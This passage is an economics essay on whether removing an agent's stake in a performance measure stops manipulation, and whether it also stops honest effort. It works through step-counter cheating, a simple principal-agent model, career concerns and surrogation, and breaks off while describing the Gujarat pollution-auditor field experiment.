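# Performance measures in which the decision-maker has no stake: whether manipulation stops, and whether effort stops too

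## What a stake in a measure is

A performance measure is a number or report used to judge how well a person, a firm or a public service is doing, such as exam scores, hospital waiting times or a factory's pollution readings. It almost always stands in for something harder to observe, and the people being judged can often change the number without changing what it stands for. Economists and accountants have written a great deal about how to limit this when pay or punishment depends on the result. A narrower question is what happens when the person who can influence the result has no stake in it. That person seems to have no reason to fake the number, but perhaps also no reason to do the honest work that would have improved it.

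Insurers and employers hand out step counters to get people walking, and some pay for the results. Fortune (2016) described a programme in which UnitedHealthcare, a large American health insurer, paid employees of the companies it covers up to $1,460 a year for meeting daily activity goals. When a higher step count brings a reward, some people find easier ways than walking to raise it. *Fitbit Users Are Finding Creative Ways to Cheat* (Wieczner, 2016) collected reports of people who strapped their trackers to ceiling fans, power tools, hamster wheels and dogs to win office fitness contests. A dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day, while the usual target for a person is 10,000. In China, according to Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap*, online shops sold a cradle that swings a phone back and forth and adds 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour. It cost 20 to 60 yuan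 ($3 to $9), and one seller made more than 25,000 sales in a month.

If the contest ends, the insurer stops paying and nobody else looks at the count, the wearer no longer has any reason to tie the tracker to the dog. The wearer may also have less reason to go for a walk.

The *measure* is the number or report that someone uses to judge performance, in this case the step count. The *goal* is what the measure stands for, here exercise and, behind that, health. Economists call the party who wants the goal achieved the *principal* (the insurer) and the party who acts the *agent* (the walker). An agent has a *stake* in the measure if the measure's value changes the agent's payoff in any way. Cash per step is a direct stake. An *indirect stake* comes through something other than pay, such as reputation, promotion, rehiring, a budget or a bribe.

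*Manipulation*, or gaming, moves the measure without advancing the goal, while *legitimate improvement* moves the measure by advancing the goal. A walk is legitimate improvement, the ceiling fan is manipulation, and walking with unusually short strides is some of each. Manipulation doesn't have to involve a lie. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the economics of incentives, Gibbons (2001) recalls that division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying early for services they had not yet received. Firms do both for ordinary reasons, but these managers did them to make the earnings figures look better, at some cost to the company.

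Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. People who apply these laws usually assume that someone gains from the number.

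An agent's stake in the measure explains only some of the failures grouped under Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four kinds, and only the adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims. A measure can also fail because selecting the highest scores selects for lucky errors, because the old relationship does not hold at extreme values, or because the principal's own intervention changes how the measure and the goal are connected. An employer who gives a prize to the top walker out of a thousand honest ones will tend to reward someone whose tracker overcounts. A wind gauge that reads too low in a gale misleads its owner even though nobody profits. Removing the agent's stake can help only when the problem arises because someone wants the number to change.

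### A model with two kinds of effort

A simple model shows what removing a stake does. The agent chooses an amount of honest effort, e, and an amount of manipulation, m, both at least zero. The principal sees only the measure, e + m, while the goal advances only by e.

The agent receives a fixed salary s, plus b for each unit of the measure, so b is the size of the stake. The agent also puts a value of t on each unit of honest effort, apart from any reward for the measure. This is *intrinsic motivation*: enjoyment of the walk, pride in the work, concern for the patient. Honest effort costs the agent e²/2 and manipulation costs k·m²/2, which means that each further unit of either is more burdensome than the last. The number k captures how expensive it is to fake, whether through trouble, risk of detection or bad conscience. Altogether the agent's payoff is

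s + b(e + m) + t·e − e²/2 − k·m²/2.

The agent keeps adding honest effort until one more unit brings in only what it costs. That unit brings b + t, and its cost (the slope of e²/2) is e, so

e = b + t.

One more unit of manipulation brings b and costs k·m, so

m = b/k.

The salary has dropped out, since the agent receives it whatever happens. With k = 2 the formulas give the following.

| Stake b | Intrinsic motivation t | Honest effort e | Manipulation m | Measure e + m |
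|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 1.55 |

In the top row, a third of the measured performance is fake. Setting the stake to zero removes that third, but it also removes the genuine two-thirds, because this agent was working only for the reward. An agent with t = 0.8 and no stake puts in more honest effort than the paid but uninterested agent and doesn't manipulate, so the measure equals what the agent actually did. Enthusiasts for abolishing bonuses might overlook the bottom row, where even a well-motivated agent works less without the stake, 0.8 against 1.3. In this model, cutting the stake from b to zero always reduces manipulation by b/k and honest effort by b. How strong the stake should be, given that tradeoff, is a separate problem.

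The model closely resembles one of Gibbons's examples, but adds k and t. In that example, the agent's contribution is a₁ but the performance measure is a₁ + a₂, so any bonus on the measure also encourages a₂, which contributes nothing. Both actions rise in proportion to the bonus, and on a constant wage the agent does neither.

The case for including t comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which started this line of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom do not assume that all work is unpleasant. A worker may enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it, so a fixed wage can still produce some effort. They add that this hardly matters in models with a single task, but can matter a good deal when there are several, since the principal may then be relying on unmeasured work.

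The model makes two simplifying assumptions that may not hold. First, it holds t fixed as b changes, although payment might well reduce or increase a person's liking for a task. Second, it treats the costs of working and faking as separate, so that faking takes nothing away from working. Gibbons makes the same assumption and notes that it excludes a potentially important case, in which the two actions compete for the agent's attention. When they do compete, and faking is easy enough, a stake can push honest effort below what the agent would have supplied without one. A student in Guangdong told Sixth Tone that classmates with the phone-swinging cradle could gain 5,000 steps by napping, which takes time they could have spent walking.

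*Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults* (Bachireddy, Joung and colleagues, 2019) provides experimental evidence on the effort side of the model. The study used an online platform that normally pays users ten cents per 10,000 steps. It covered 3,515 users, excluding the most active. For two weeks, the researchers kept about a quarter of them on the usual rate as a control group and offered the others, on average, twenty times as much. Participants had averaged about 6,800 steps a day before the trial. During it, the better-paid groups logged 135 more steps a day than the control group, or about 2 percent more. In the three weeks after the usual rate returned, the researchers found no significant difference overall.

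So most of the walking did not depend on the stake, and the small part that did went away with it, much as e = b + t would suggest, though the fit is loose. A pedometer records e + m, so we cannot tell from the trial how many of the 135 steps people actually walked. Participants also kept receiving the token rate, so the stake was reduced but not removed. One group, which had received the same higher rate every day, was still about 330 steps a day ahead of the control group a week after the extra money stopped, and had lost that lead by the third week.

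Longer payments may have more lasting effects. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a systematic review of six studies, found inconsistent effects after payments ended. In one case, though, paying $10 per gym visit for eight weeks was followed by lasting increases in gym use of 3.6 percentage points among people who had not been members and 9.3 points among members. A one-period model leaves out habits. If people form them, t is higher after the payments than before, and removing the stake reduces effort by less than the table implies.

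### When the stake has really gone

The prediction m = 0 requires the agent's payoff to be independent of the measure, now and in the future, for every action the agent could take. Setting the bonus to zero does not by itself make b zero.

The first half of that condition usually fails because of a threshold. Guangdong University of Foreign Studies told its students to reach at least 10,000 steps a day. A student who has already logged 12,000 gains nothing from another step, but had a considerable stake earlier in the day, before reaching the target. An observer who looked only at the later moment might conclude that the student had no stake. Gibbons points out that bonuses with a hurdle generally work this way, since the incentive disappears for the rest of the period once the agent's running total has passed the hurdle.

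Future stakes are harder to deal with, because often nobody wrote them into a contract. Gibbons observes that even where current pay involves no incentives, assessments of current performance may decide later pay, promotion and whether the person keeps the job. Suppose that the hope of promotion is worth 0.2 to the agent per unit of the measure. With k = 2, an agent on a flat salary will still manipulate by 0.1. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 tried to improve her performance rating by giving her geography students answers to statewide tests of basic skills.

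Some stakes have no obvious connection with a career at all. WeRun, the step-counting function of the Chinese app WeChat, ranks users against their friends, and each day's leader gets to choose the cover picture on the ranking page. One 23-year-old told Sixth Tone that she had bought the cradle in order to put her favourite actress there. An IT technician in Xi'an lost a 200-yuan bet to a colleague who had logged 62,000 steps in a day, and was sure the colleague had used one. (He may have been wrong. But at those prices the device would pay for itself with a single won bet.)

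Anyone who cares about what follows from a number has a reason to move it, even if the motive is kind. One buyer used the cradle to plant trees through a payment app that converted users' steps into trees in Inner Mongolia. One of the varieties that required more steps took around 850,000, and the buyer was delighted to no longer have to shake the phone by hand. This stake was at least partly unselfish. Similarly, a teacher with no bonus to earn may still mark generously if a pupil's university place depends on the grade. In the model, devotion to the work counts as intrinsic motivation only when it is directed at the goal, while devotion to the consequences of the measure is part of b.

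### Costly and free manipulation

When the stake is zero, manipulation affects the agent's payoff only by subtracting k·m²/2. If k is above zero, the agent therefore strictly prefers not to manipulate.

If manipulation is free (k = 0), the prediction no longer holds, because every level of m gives the agent the same payoff. This is *indifference*, and theory does not predict which action an indifferent person takes. The agent may report honestly out of habit, or round up to please a colleague. A small bribe is enough to determine the choice, and so is a grudge, which works like a bribe but can push the number down. A bribe of 0.01 per unit of the measure produces manipulation of 0.005 when k = 2, which nobody would notice. When k = 0.01, the same bribe produces manipulation of 1, more than the entire honest effort of the motivated agent in the table. When k = 0, manipulation is limited only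 by the range of the measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom are more hopeful about indifference. Their salaried worker is indifferent among a range of ways to divide effort between tasks, and is therefore willing to divide it as the principal prefers. That seems reasonable when only the principal has a preference. If a supplier, a parent or a politician also cares about the measured result, the worker is just as willing to do what they prefer.

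It follows that removing a stake works best when manipulation is also made harder or riskier. Technology can make it harder. Northwestern University's *Nearly cheat-proof smartphone knows if you're faking activity* (2016) describes how researchers trained phone-based trackers to recognise deception, such as shaking the phone while lounging on a couch, and raised the accuracy of the readings to 84 percent. In the model, that is an increase in k. Enforcement can make manipulation riskier, but WeChat's was weaker: a spokeswoman told Sixth Tone that the company had the right to close the accounts of people who manipulate data but had not yet closed any for this reason. Theories of executive pay also commonly assume that managers lose something by manipulating their own performance measures. *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation* (Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic, 2014), for example, studies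 contracts under this assumption.

The shape of the cost matters as well as its size. With a cost of k·m²/2, the first small amount of manipulation costs almost nothing, so any stake, however slight, produces some. In practice, manipulation often begins with something the agent is reluctant to do, such as telling a direct lie or forging a signature. Suppose that each unit of manipulation carries an additional cost of c. The agent then does none until b exceeds c, and beyond that point m = (b − c)/k. With c = 0.1, a leftover stake of 0.05 leads to no manipulation and still produces 0.05 of honest effort. A principal may therefore not need to remove every indirect stake, provided that the remaining ones are weak and the agent has scruples.

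### No stake and an aligned stake

An agent with no stake in a measure is easily confused with one whose stake is aligned with the measure's purpose, because neither manipulates the measure. However, only the agent with the aligned stake has a reason to work.

A stake is *aligned* with the principal's interest when the agent can gain from it only by advancing the goal. In the model, a stake in the measure becomes aligned as manipulation becomes impossibly difficult. As k grows without limit, m = b/k approaches zero while e = b + t stays the same. The uninterested agent from the top row of the table, with b = 0.5, would still supply 0.5 of honest effort and would fake nothing. Removing the stake would also eliminate the faking, but it would eliminate all the effort too.

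Most measures are only partly aligned with the goal. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that when the agent's payoff depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract generally falls short of the best possible incentives, even if the agent does not mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Gibbons represents this relationship with two arrows, one for how much each action advances the goal and one for how much each action changes the measure. The cosine of the angle between them is the degree of alignment. For example, walking increases both exercise and the step count, while faking steps increases only the count, so the goal's arrow is (1, 0) and the measure's is (1, 1). The angle between them is 45 degrees, with a cosine of about 0.71. If the measure responded only to faking, the angle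 would be 90 degrees and the cosine zero.

Correlation is a poor substitute for this test, because a measure can look good until someone has a reason to raise it. Gibbons notes that a division's accounting earnings and its parent firm's share price may rise and fall together for years because the business cycle moves both, yet a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long-term investments that the share price reflects.

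An agent can also share the goal itself and have no stake in the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that if principal and agent have the same objective, the best outcome requires no incentive pay. The same holds in the small model. If each unit of honest effort is worth 1 to the principal, the benefit less the cost of effort, e − e²/2, is greatest at e = 1, which is the effort an agent with t = 1 and b = 0 supplies. The textbook way to create such an agent is to hand over the results of the work, as when a manager buys the shop and keeps the profits. But the parties must be able to observe those results well enough, and principals usually rely on a stand-in measure because the goal is hard to observe.

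For someone who reports a number but does nothing to produce it, an aligned stake is a *stake in accuracy*, meaning a reward for reporting the correct number, whether it is high or low. A clerk on a fixed salary who copies step counts into a spreadsheet has no reason to inflate them, but also no reason to check them for errors. A stake in accuracy would give the clerk a reason to check, without a reason to prefer a high count to a low one.

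## When an employee should be paid nothing for a measured result

Removing a stake ends the faking but also takes away some honest effort, so a principal who is deciding whether to reward a measure has to compare the two. As before, let each unit of honest effort e be worth 1 to the principal. Now let each unit of manipulation m also do some harm, h. At Heinz, for instance, h would include the cost of shipping goods at the wrong time. The total surplus is the value of the effort, less the harm from manipulation, less what both of them cost the agent:

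S = e − h·m − e²/2 − k·m²/2.

The reward b does not appear, because whatever the principal pays, the agent receives. It matters only through the agent's response, which is e = b + t and m = b/k. If the principal raises b slightly, honest effort goes up by the same amount and manipulation by 1/k times that amount. Each extra unit of effort is worth 1 and costs b + t. Each extra unit of manipulation does harm h and costs k·m, which equals b. The principal should go on raising the reward until the gain on one side only just covers the loss on the other:

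1 − (b + t) = (h + b)/k.

Solving for b gives the best reward,

b* = (1 − t − h/k) / (1 + 1/k),

or zero if that is negative. (A negative reward would discourage honest effort when there is no manipulation left to prevent.) The table applies the formula with h = 0.5.

| Intrinsic motivation t | Cost of faking k | Best reward b* | Surplus with no reward | Surplus with a reward of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
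| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.3075 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2675 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |

An agent with no interest in the work should get a reward of 0.5, even though a third of the resulting performance is fake, because without the reward the agent would do no work. For an agent with t = 0.8, the best reward is zero. A reward of 0.5 would raise this agent's honest effort from 0.8 to 1.3 but reduce the surplus from 0.48 to 0.2675. Nearly all of that loss comes from the manipulation. The extra effort also lowers the surplus slightly, because each unit of effort beyond 1 costs more than it brings in.

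Paying nothing is best whenever t + h/k is at least 1. Intrinsic motivation (t) strengthens the case for paying nothing because a motivated agent already does the most valuable work unpaid, so a reward adds only work that is worth little more than the effort it takes. Easy manipulation (a low k) strengthens it because each unit of reward then produces more faking, and h measures the harm that faking does. If manipulation does no harm and the agent has no other motivation, some reward is always worth paying, however easy the result is to fake. With k = 0.1, for example, the best reward is then about 0.09.

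The surplus above leaves out the satisfaction, t·e, that the agent gets from the work. That is reasonable for a nurse who works hard out of concern for the patients, because the value of the effort already includes the patients' benefit. If the agent simply enjoys the work, the satisfaction is an additional benefit and should be counted. The ideal effort then rises to 1 + t, and the best reward becomes (1 − h/k)/(1 + 1/k), which is 0.5 in each of the first three rows. So an employee who shares the employer's aims is a better candidate for flat pay than one who only likes the job.

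### Work that competes for attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention this balance only in a footnote, where they note that if manipulation wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the genuine work it encourages. Their main argument for fixed pay doesn't depend on manipulation. They wanted to explain why real contracts contain so few of the incentives that economic theory recommended. For example, homeowners seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such clauses, so difficulty in writing them can't be the reason homeowners leave them out.

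Suppose a builder is happy to work eight hours a day but would find a ninth a burden. Some of that time goes into things nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, courtesy and helpful advice. The rest goes into keeping to the schedule, which is easy to measure. How tiring the work is depends only on the total hours, however the builder divides them. A job done with no care at all is worthless to the homeowner.

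On a flat fee, the builder works eight hours and doesn't mind how to divide them, so the homeowner can ask for the best mixture. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, each hour moved from care to speed earns the builder money and takes no extra effort, so the builder moves all of them, however small the bonus. The bonus may also lead the builder to work a ninth hour, but the job is worthless because none of the time goes into care. A penalty for punctuality would be no better, since the builder would neglect the schedule and work shorter days. The flat fee is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This result was new, because weak incentives had usually been explained by workers' dislike of an uncertain income.

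Finishing on time is a legitimate improvement because the homeowner wants it. So a reward can be harmful even when nobody can fake the measure.

The conclusion that the bonus should be exactly zero depends on rather extreme assumptions, especially that an hour of one kind of work is precisely as tiring as an hour of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, which they illustrate with a teacher whose pupils are tested on basic skills but not on reasoning. Ignoring risk, the best reward for the test result equals the value of the basic skills minus the value of the reasoning they displace. If a unit of basic skills is worth 1 and displaces 0.3 of a unit of reasoning worth 2, the best reward is 0.4. If it displaces 0.6, the formula gives −0.2, meaning that the school should pay the teacher less when scores go up. But a teacher who can lower the scores without effort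 would then do so, so the best feasible reward is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching one thing makes it easier to teach the other, the school should instead reward the test result more generously.

Some of the evidence cited for this theory comes from fast food. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise very similar. According to the theory, franchisees look after the long-term value of the business because they own it, even when they have a strong incentive to sell more today, whereas a salaried manager given the same incentive might let the restaurant run down. Electronics manufacturers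 showed a similar pattern. The best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives on commission, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. These comparisons fit the theory, but they are correlations, and firms may have had other reasons for their choices.

An employer who wants to avoid both the distortion and the loss of effort can divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones, even if the two workers are equally suited to both. Another option is to keep the reward but hide how it will be calculated. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who cannot predict the questions have to study everything.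 Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analysed a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and, under a published formula, concentrates too much on that one. If the worker dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will earn more, doing some of each is safer. But the worker also dislikes the uncertainty, and the employer has to compensate for it.

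Baker (1992) argues for weaker rewards even when an employee has only one task. The employee often knows better than the employer when effort is useful, and a reward tied to an imperfect measure encourages effort when it raises the measure. A salesperson on commission works hardest when revenue is easiest to bring in, which may not be when sales are most profitable. The employer's best response is to pay a lower commission than the usual theory implies.

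Gibbons's two arrows, one for the goal and one for the measure, show how much lower the reward should be. If effort costs follow the same squared form as above, the best reward is the dot product of the two arrows (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the squared length of the measure's arrow. For walking and faking steps, the arrows were (1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives a reward of 1/2. If faking also does harm h, the goal's arrow becomes (1, −h) and the reward falls to (1 − h)/2, which is the formula for b* with k = 1 and t = 0. The reward reaches zero when h = 1, because the arrows are then at right angles and rewarding the measure does the goal as much harm as good.

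### Careers and the difficulty of promising flat pay

An employee on flat pay can still have an indirect stake in the measured result. Besides promotion, *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* lists better projects and permission to work remotely among the rewards for measured performance. Uber drivers and Airbnb hosts can earn better matches with customers. Even if an employer offers none of these, other employers may see the result. Economists use the term *career concerns* for a worker's wish to look able to the people who will decide on later pay and jobs.

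In Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2007), in *Incentives in Markets, Firms, and Governments*, career concerns are the only incentive. Their model again uses teachers, and it has two years. Nobody knows how able a teacher is, not even the teacher. Parents agree on a salary before each year begins, so this year's test scores cannot affect this year's pay. A score depends on the teacher's ability, on good effort that educates the child, on bad effort such as rote drilling or cheating, and on luck. After the first year the parents look at the scores and revise their estimate of the teacher's ability. For each point by which a score beats expectations, the estimate goes up by

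β = v/(v + σ²),

where v is the parents' initial uncertainty about ability and σ² is the amount of luck in the scores (both as variances). If these are equal, an extra point on the test raises the estimate by half a point. Suppose that parents compete to hire teachers and therefore pay 1 for each point of estimated ability, and that a teacher values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. An extra point is then worth 0.45 to a teacher who has no bonus at all. In the second year there is no later salary to influence, so these teachers neither drill nor make any effort to teach.

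Parents in this model can work out how much drilling a teacher in this position will do, and they subtract its effect from the score before estimating her ability. If she stopped drilling, they would still make the subtraction and she would look less able than she is, so she carries on. All the teachers put in effort that raises scores without educating anyone, and none of them gains by it.

Whether the resulting incentive is too strong depends on how easy scores are to inflate. If they are hard to inflate, career concerns give teachers too little reason to work, and weakening those concerns further would be a mistake. If they are easy to inflate, everyone would be better off with weaker incentives, but someone has to be able to commit to them. Teachers who compete individually for pupils can't, because parents will always pay more for a teacher who looks better. A school can try by publishing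 only the average score of a team. In a team of five, an extra point in one class raises the average by a fifth of a point, so the incentive in the example falls from 0.45 to 0.09.

However, the school still gains from higher scores. If its owner can see how each teacher performs, the owner has a reason to reward the best performers privately, whatever the school has announced. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the owner sees individual results as clearly as parents would in an open market, teachers again face the full market incentive.

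They argue that a government may be better placed to keep the promise, even if the politician in charge is entirely self-interested. Parents who compare competing schools can tell when a test was unusually easy, because every school's scores go up. If one minister runs all the schools, voters can't make that comparison, so they give the minister only part of the credit for a rise. The minister then has less reason to press teachers for higher scores. Politicians may also lose office for reasons unrelated to schools, which makes a reputation for good results less valuable to them.

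This argument explains why governments would have weak incentives, but it doesn't show that those incentives reach zero. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that voters can make some comparisons where local politicians run local school districts, as in the United States, and that incentives may become too weak in an unstable political system. They also acknowledge that a private monopoly would prevent comparisons too, although they think a government would find it hard to grant one without being accused of favouritism.

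Part of their evidence comes from pensions. Malaysia's government-run fund cost $10 a year per active member to administer, or 0.32 percent of the earnings it covered. Chile's private funds cost $51.60, or 1.70 percent, and most of the extra money went on advertising and sales agents who persuaded people to switch funds. This spending is a good example of effort that only improves appearances, but comparing two countries can't show how much of the difference is due to incentives.

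Career concerns also need not reward every improvement equally. *Motivation Under Monopsony* (Stratton, 2026) models workers who seldom receive offers from other employers. These workers get a small pay rise for unexpectedly good performance, but take a large pay cut or lose their job for unexpectedly bad performance. They therefore aim for acceptable results and avoid risky projects, even when the risk would be worth taking. In the small model, b is high below the acceptable level and low above it, much as with a daily step target.

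### When gaming costs less than improving

In the small model, a rewarded agent always does some honest work and some faking. If each extra unit of either is equally hard, instead of harder than the last, the agent will use only the easier method. Computer scientists study this situation as *strategic classification*, where people change the information about themselves to get a favourable decision, such as a loan or a university place, from an algorithm. A job applicant, for example, can learn a skill or just add it to a CV.

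Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, summarise the main result for a single decision: applicants take the easiest action that gets them over the threshold. If gaming is easier than improvement, as it usually is, and no one subsidises honest effort, a reward for passing produces only gaming and is wasted for a principal who cares about real improvement.

Their own model makes the decision a repeated one, which helps because a skill lasts and a fake does not. Suppose that a professional has to renew a certificate every year, and that a point on the test costs 10 to earn by studying and 4 by cheating. Someone who retains 80 percent of what they learn, and who values next year's costs at 90 percent of this year's, saves 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 on next year's studying for each point learned now. The true cost of studying is therefore 2.8, which is less than the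 cost of cheating. Someone who retains only half saves 4.5, so the true cost is 5.5 and cheating is still cheaper. In general, with a discount factor β (0.9 here, and unrelated to the β above) and a retention rate γ, Huang and colleagues prove that the agent never improves if

(1 − βγ) × cost of improvement > cost of gaming.

No choice of thresholds can overcome this. When the inequality goes the other way, honest effort also requires a suitable threshold. With a moderately high threshold, people close to it study, people further below cheat, and people far below give up. If the threshold is too high, nobody studies. Huang and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, a series of rising thresholds, with promotion for passing and demotion for failing, can bring people to any level through honest effort alone.

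The people closest to the threshold behave differently in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), where there is a single decision and neither studying nor cheating is certain to work. Cheating costs less, but studying tends to raise the score more. An applicant studies if the additional chance of success is greater than the additional cost. Suppose studying costs 0.4 and cheating 0.1, as fractions of the value of being accepted. An applicant well below the threshold might have a 90 percent chance of passing by studying and a 50 percent chance by cheating. The difference of 0.4 exceeds the extra cost of 0.3, so this applicant studies. An applicant just below the threshold might have chances of 98 and 85 percent. The difference of 0.13 is less than the extra cost, so this applicant cheats.

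So a stricter threshold can lead more people to improve, because fewer of them are close enough for a small fake to be enough. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates how applicants will respond sets stricter thresholds purely out of self-interest. The firm still lets some qualified applicants whose scores are slightly too low get in by manipulation, because it gains from accepting them. The two models differ on who is most likely to game, so a principal would need to know whether honest gains last and how reliably faking works. In both, a principal who can change how hard honest improvement is relative to faking may not have to give up the reward.

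### Why a cleaner measure can lead to more gaming

Making a measure harder to fake is the obvious way to discourage manipulation. In the small model, manipulation is m = b/k, so increasing the difficulty of faking, k, always reduces it if the reward, b, stays the same. But if other people decide how much a good result is worth, they may give the measure more weight once they have better reason to trust it, which would increase the reward.

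Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, analysed how making a performance measure less gameable affects gaming in markets that use such measures to allocate opportunities. When the measure sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, making it harder but not impossible to game can increase gaming. This happens when differences in gaming account for most of the variation in the measure, because trust in it then rises faster than its exposure to gaming falls. If the measure instead determines who gets a fixed number of places, making it less gameable always reduces average gaming.

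A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one unit of manipulation moves the measure by g, and candidates vary equally in quality and manipulation. The variance of the measure is then one part quality to g² parts manipulation. Employers who know this will pay 1/(1 + g²) for each point, so a unit of manipulation earns g/(1 + g²). If a fixed number of places go to the top scorers, the benefit of a unit of manipulation depends instead on how far it moves a candidate relative to the spread of scores, a ratio of g/√(1 + g²).

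| Gameability g | Pay per point | Return to manipulation when the measure sets pay | Return to manipulation when rank decides places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are in different units, so only changes within each column are meaningful. When the measure sets pay, reducing g from 3 to 1 makes manipulation more profitable, and reducing it further makes manipulation less profitable. When rank decides who gets a place, every reduction in g makes manipulation less profitable. The places go to somebody whether or not anyone trusts the ranking, so greater trust doesn't increase the prize.

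A better measure may give an employee on flat pay a stake in the result when they had hardly any before. Other employers will ignore a figure known to be unreliable, but they may start using it to hire after an effort to clean it up. Likewise, an insurer that would never pay for easily faked step counts might start paying once phones can detect most of the fakes. A principal who relies on the employee having no stake should therefore check who else will use the improved number.

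### Treating the measure as the goal

All of these models assume that people know the difference between the measure and the goal, but in practice people may forget it. A manager whose task is to improve customer satisfaction may come to think of the survey score as customer satisfaction, and so neglect complaints that the survey doesn't ask about. Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In their two experiments, it was most common among participants whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy and less common among those whose pay depended on several measures of the same strategy, perhaps because it is harder to mistake several numbers for one goal.

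Pay made surrogation worse but was not necessary for it. It persisted when there was no incentive, and even when participants had to give up money to maximise the measure. In later experiments, Paul Black and three colleagues found that giving managers a measure could be enough to cause surrogation, even when their pay did not depend on it. Some managers still treated the measure as the goal after hearing that it was no more important than the other measures.

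This matters most for the employees who seemed best suited to flat pay. An employee with t = 0.8, k = 2 and no reward produced a surplus of 0.48, because all the motivation was directed at the goal. If the same employee comes to care about the measure instead, the 0.8 works like a reward. Honest effort is still 0.8, but activity that moves only the measure rises from 0 to 0.4, and with h = 0.5 the surplus falls to 0.12. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for outright faking, since someone who sincerely believes that steps are exercise would be unlikely to tie the tracker to a dog. It is more plausible for activities that look like real work, such as taking shorter strides.

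This employee gets no bonus, so cutting bonuses would not help. In a follow-up study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers were less prone to surrogation if they had helped choose the strategy that the measure represented. Taking part in the discussion without a say in the choice did not have the same effect.

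## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many performance measures come from people who report on somebody else's work. An accountant signs off a company's books, and an inspector tests a factory's waste water. The inspector can change the reading but cannot control how much the factory pollutes. The factory wants a low reading, and it usually chooses and pays the inspector, which gives the inspector a reason to want one too.

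*Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested what happens when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers ran it with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the regulator in one of India's fastest-growing industrial states.

### Auditors who depended on the plants

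In 1995, farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of public policy and funded this one. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. An audit team spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

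The court foresaw the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to audit. But hardly anyone checked the reports, and the plants still hired and paid the auditors.

The prices plants paid suggest that at least some auditors were not taking all the measurements. Plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average (about $480 at the time), and both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees.

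These auditors had two separate reasons to report inaccurately. An auditor known to be lenient would get more work, which gave auditors an indirect stake in low readings. Making up readings also saved the cost of taking them, a reason that applied even to an auditor who didn't care what the readings were. Reassigning the auditors could remove the stake in low readings, but it wouldn't change the cost of measuring.

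### The experiment

The study covered all 473 plants due for this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had chosen at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool whatever the report contained, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate ones.

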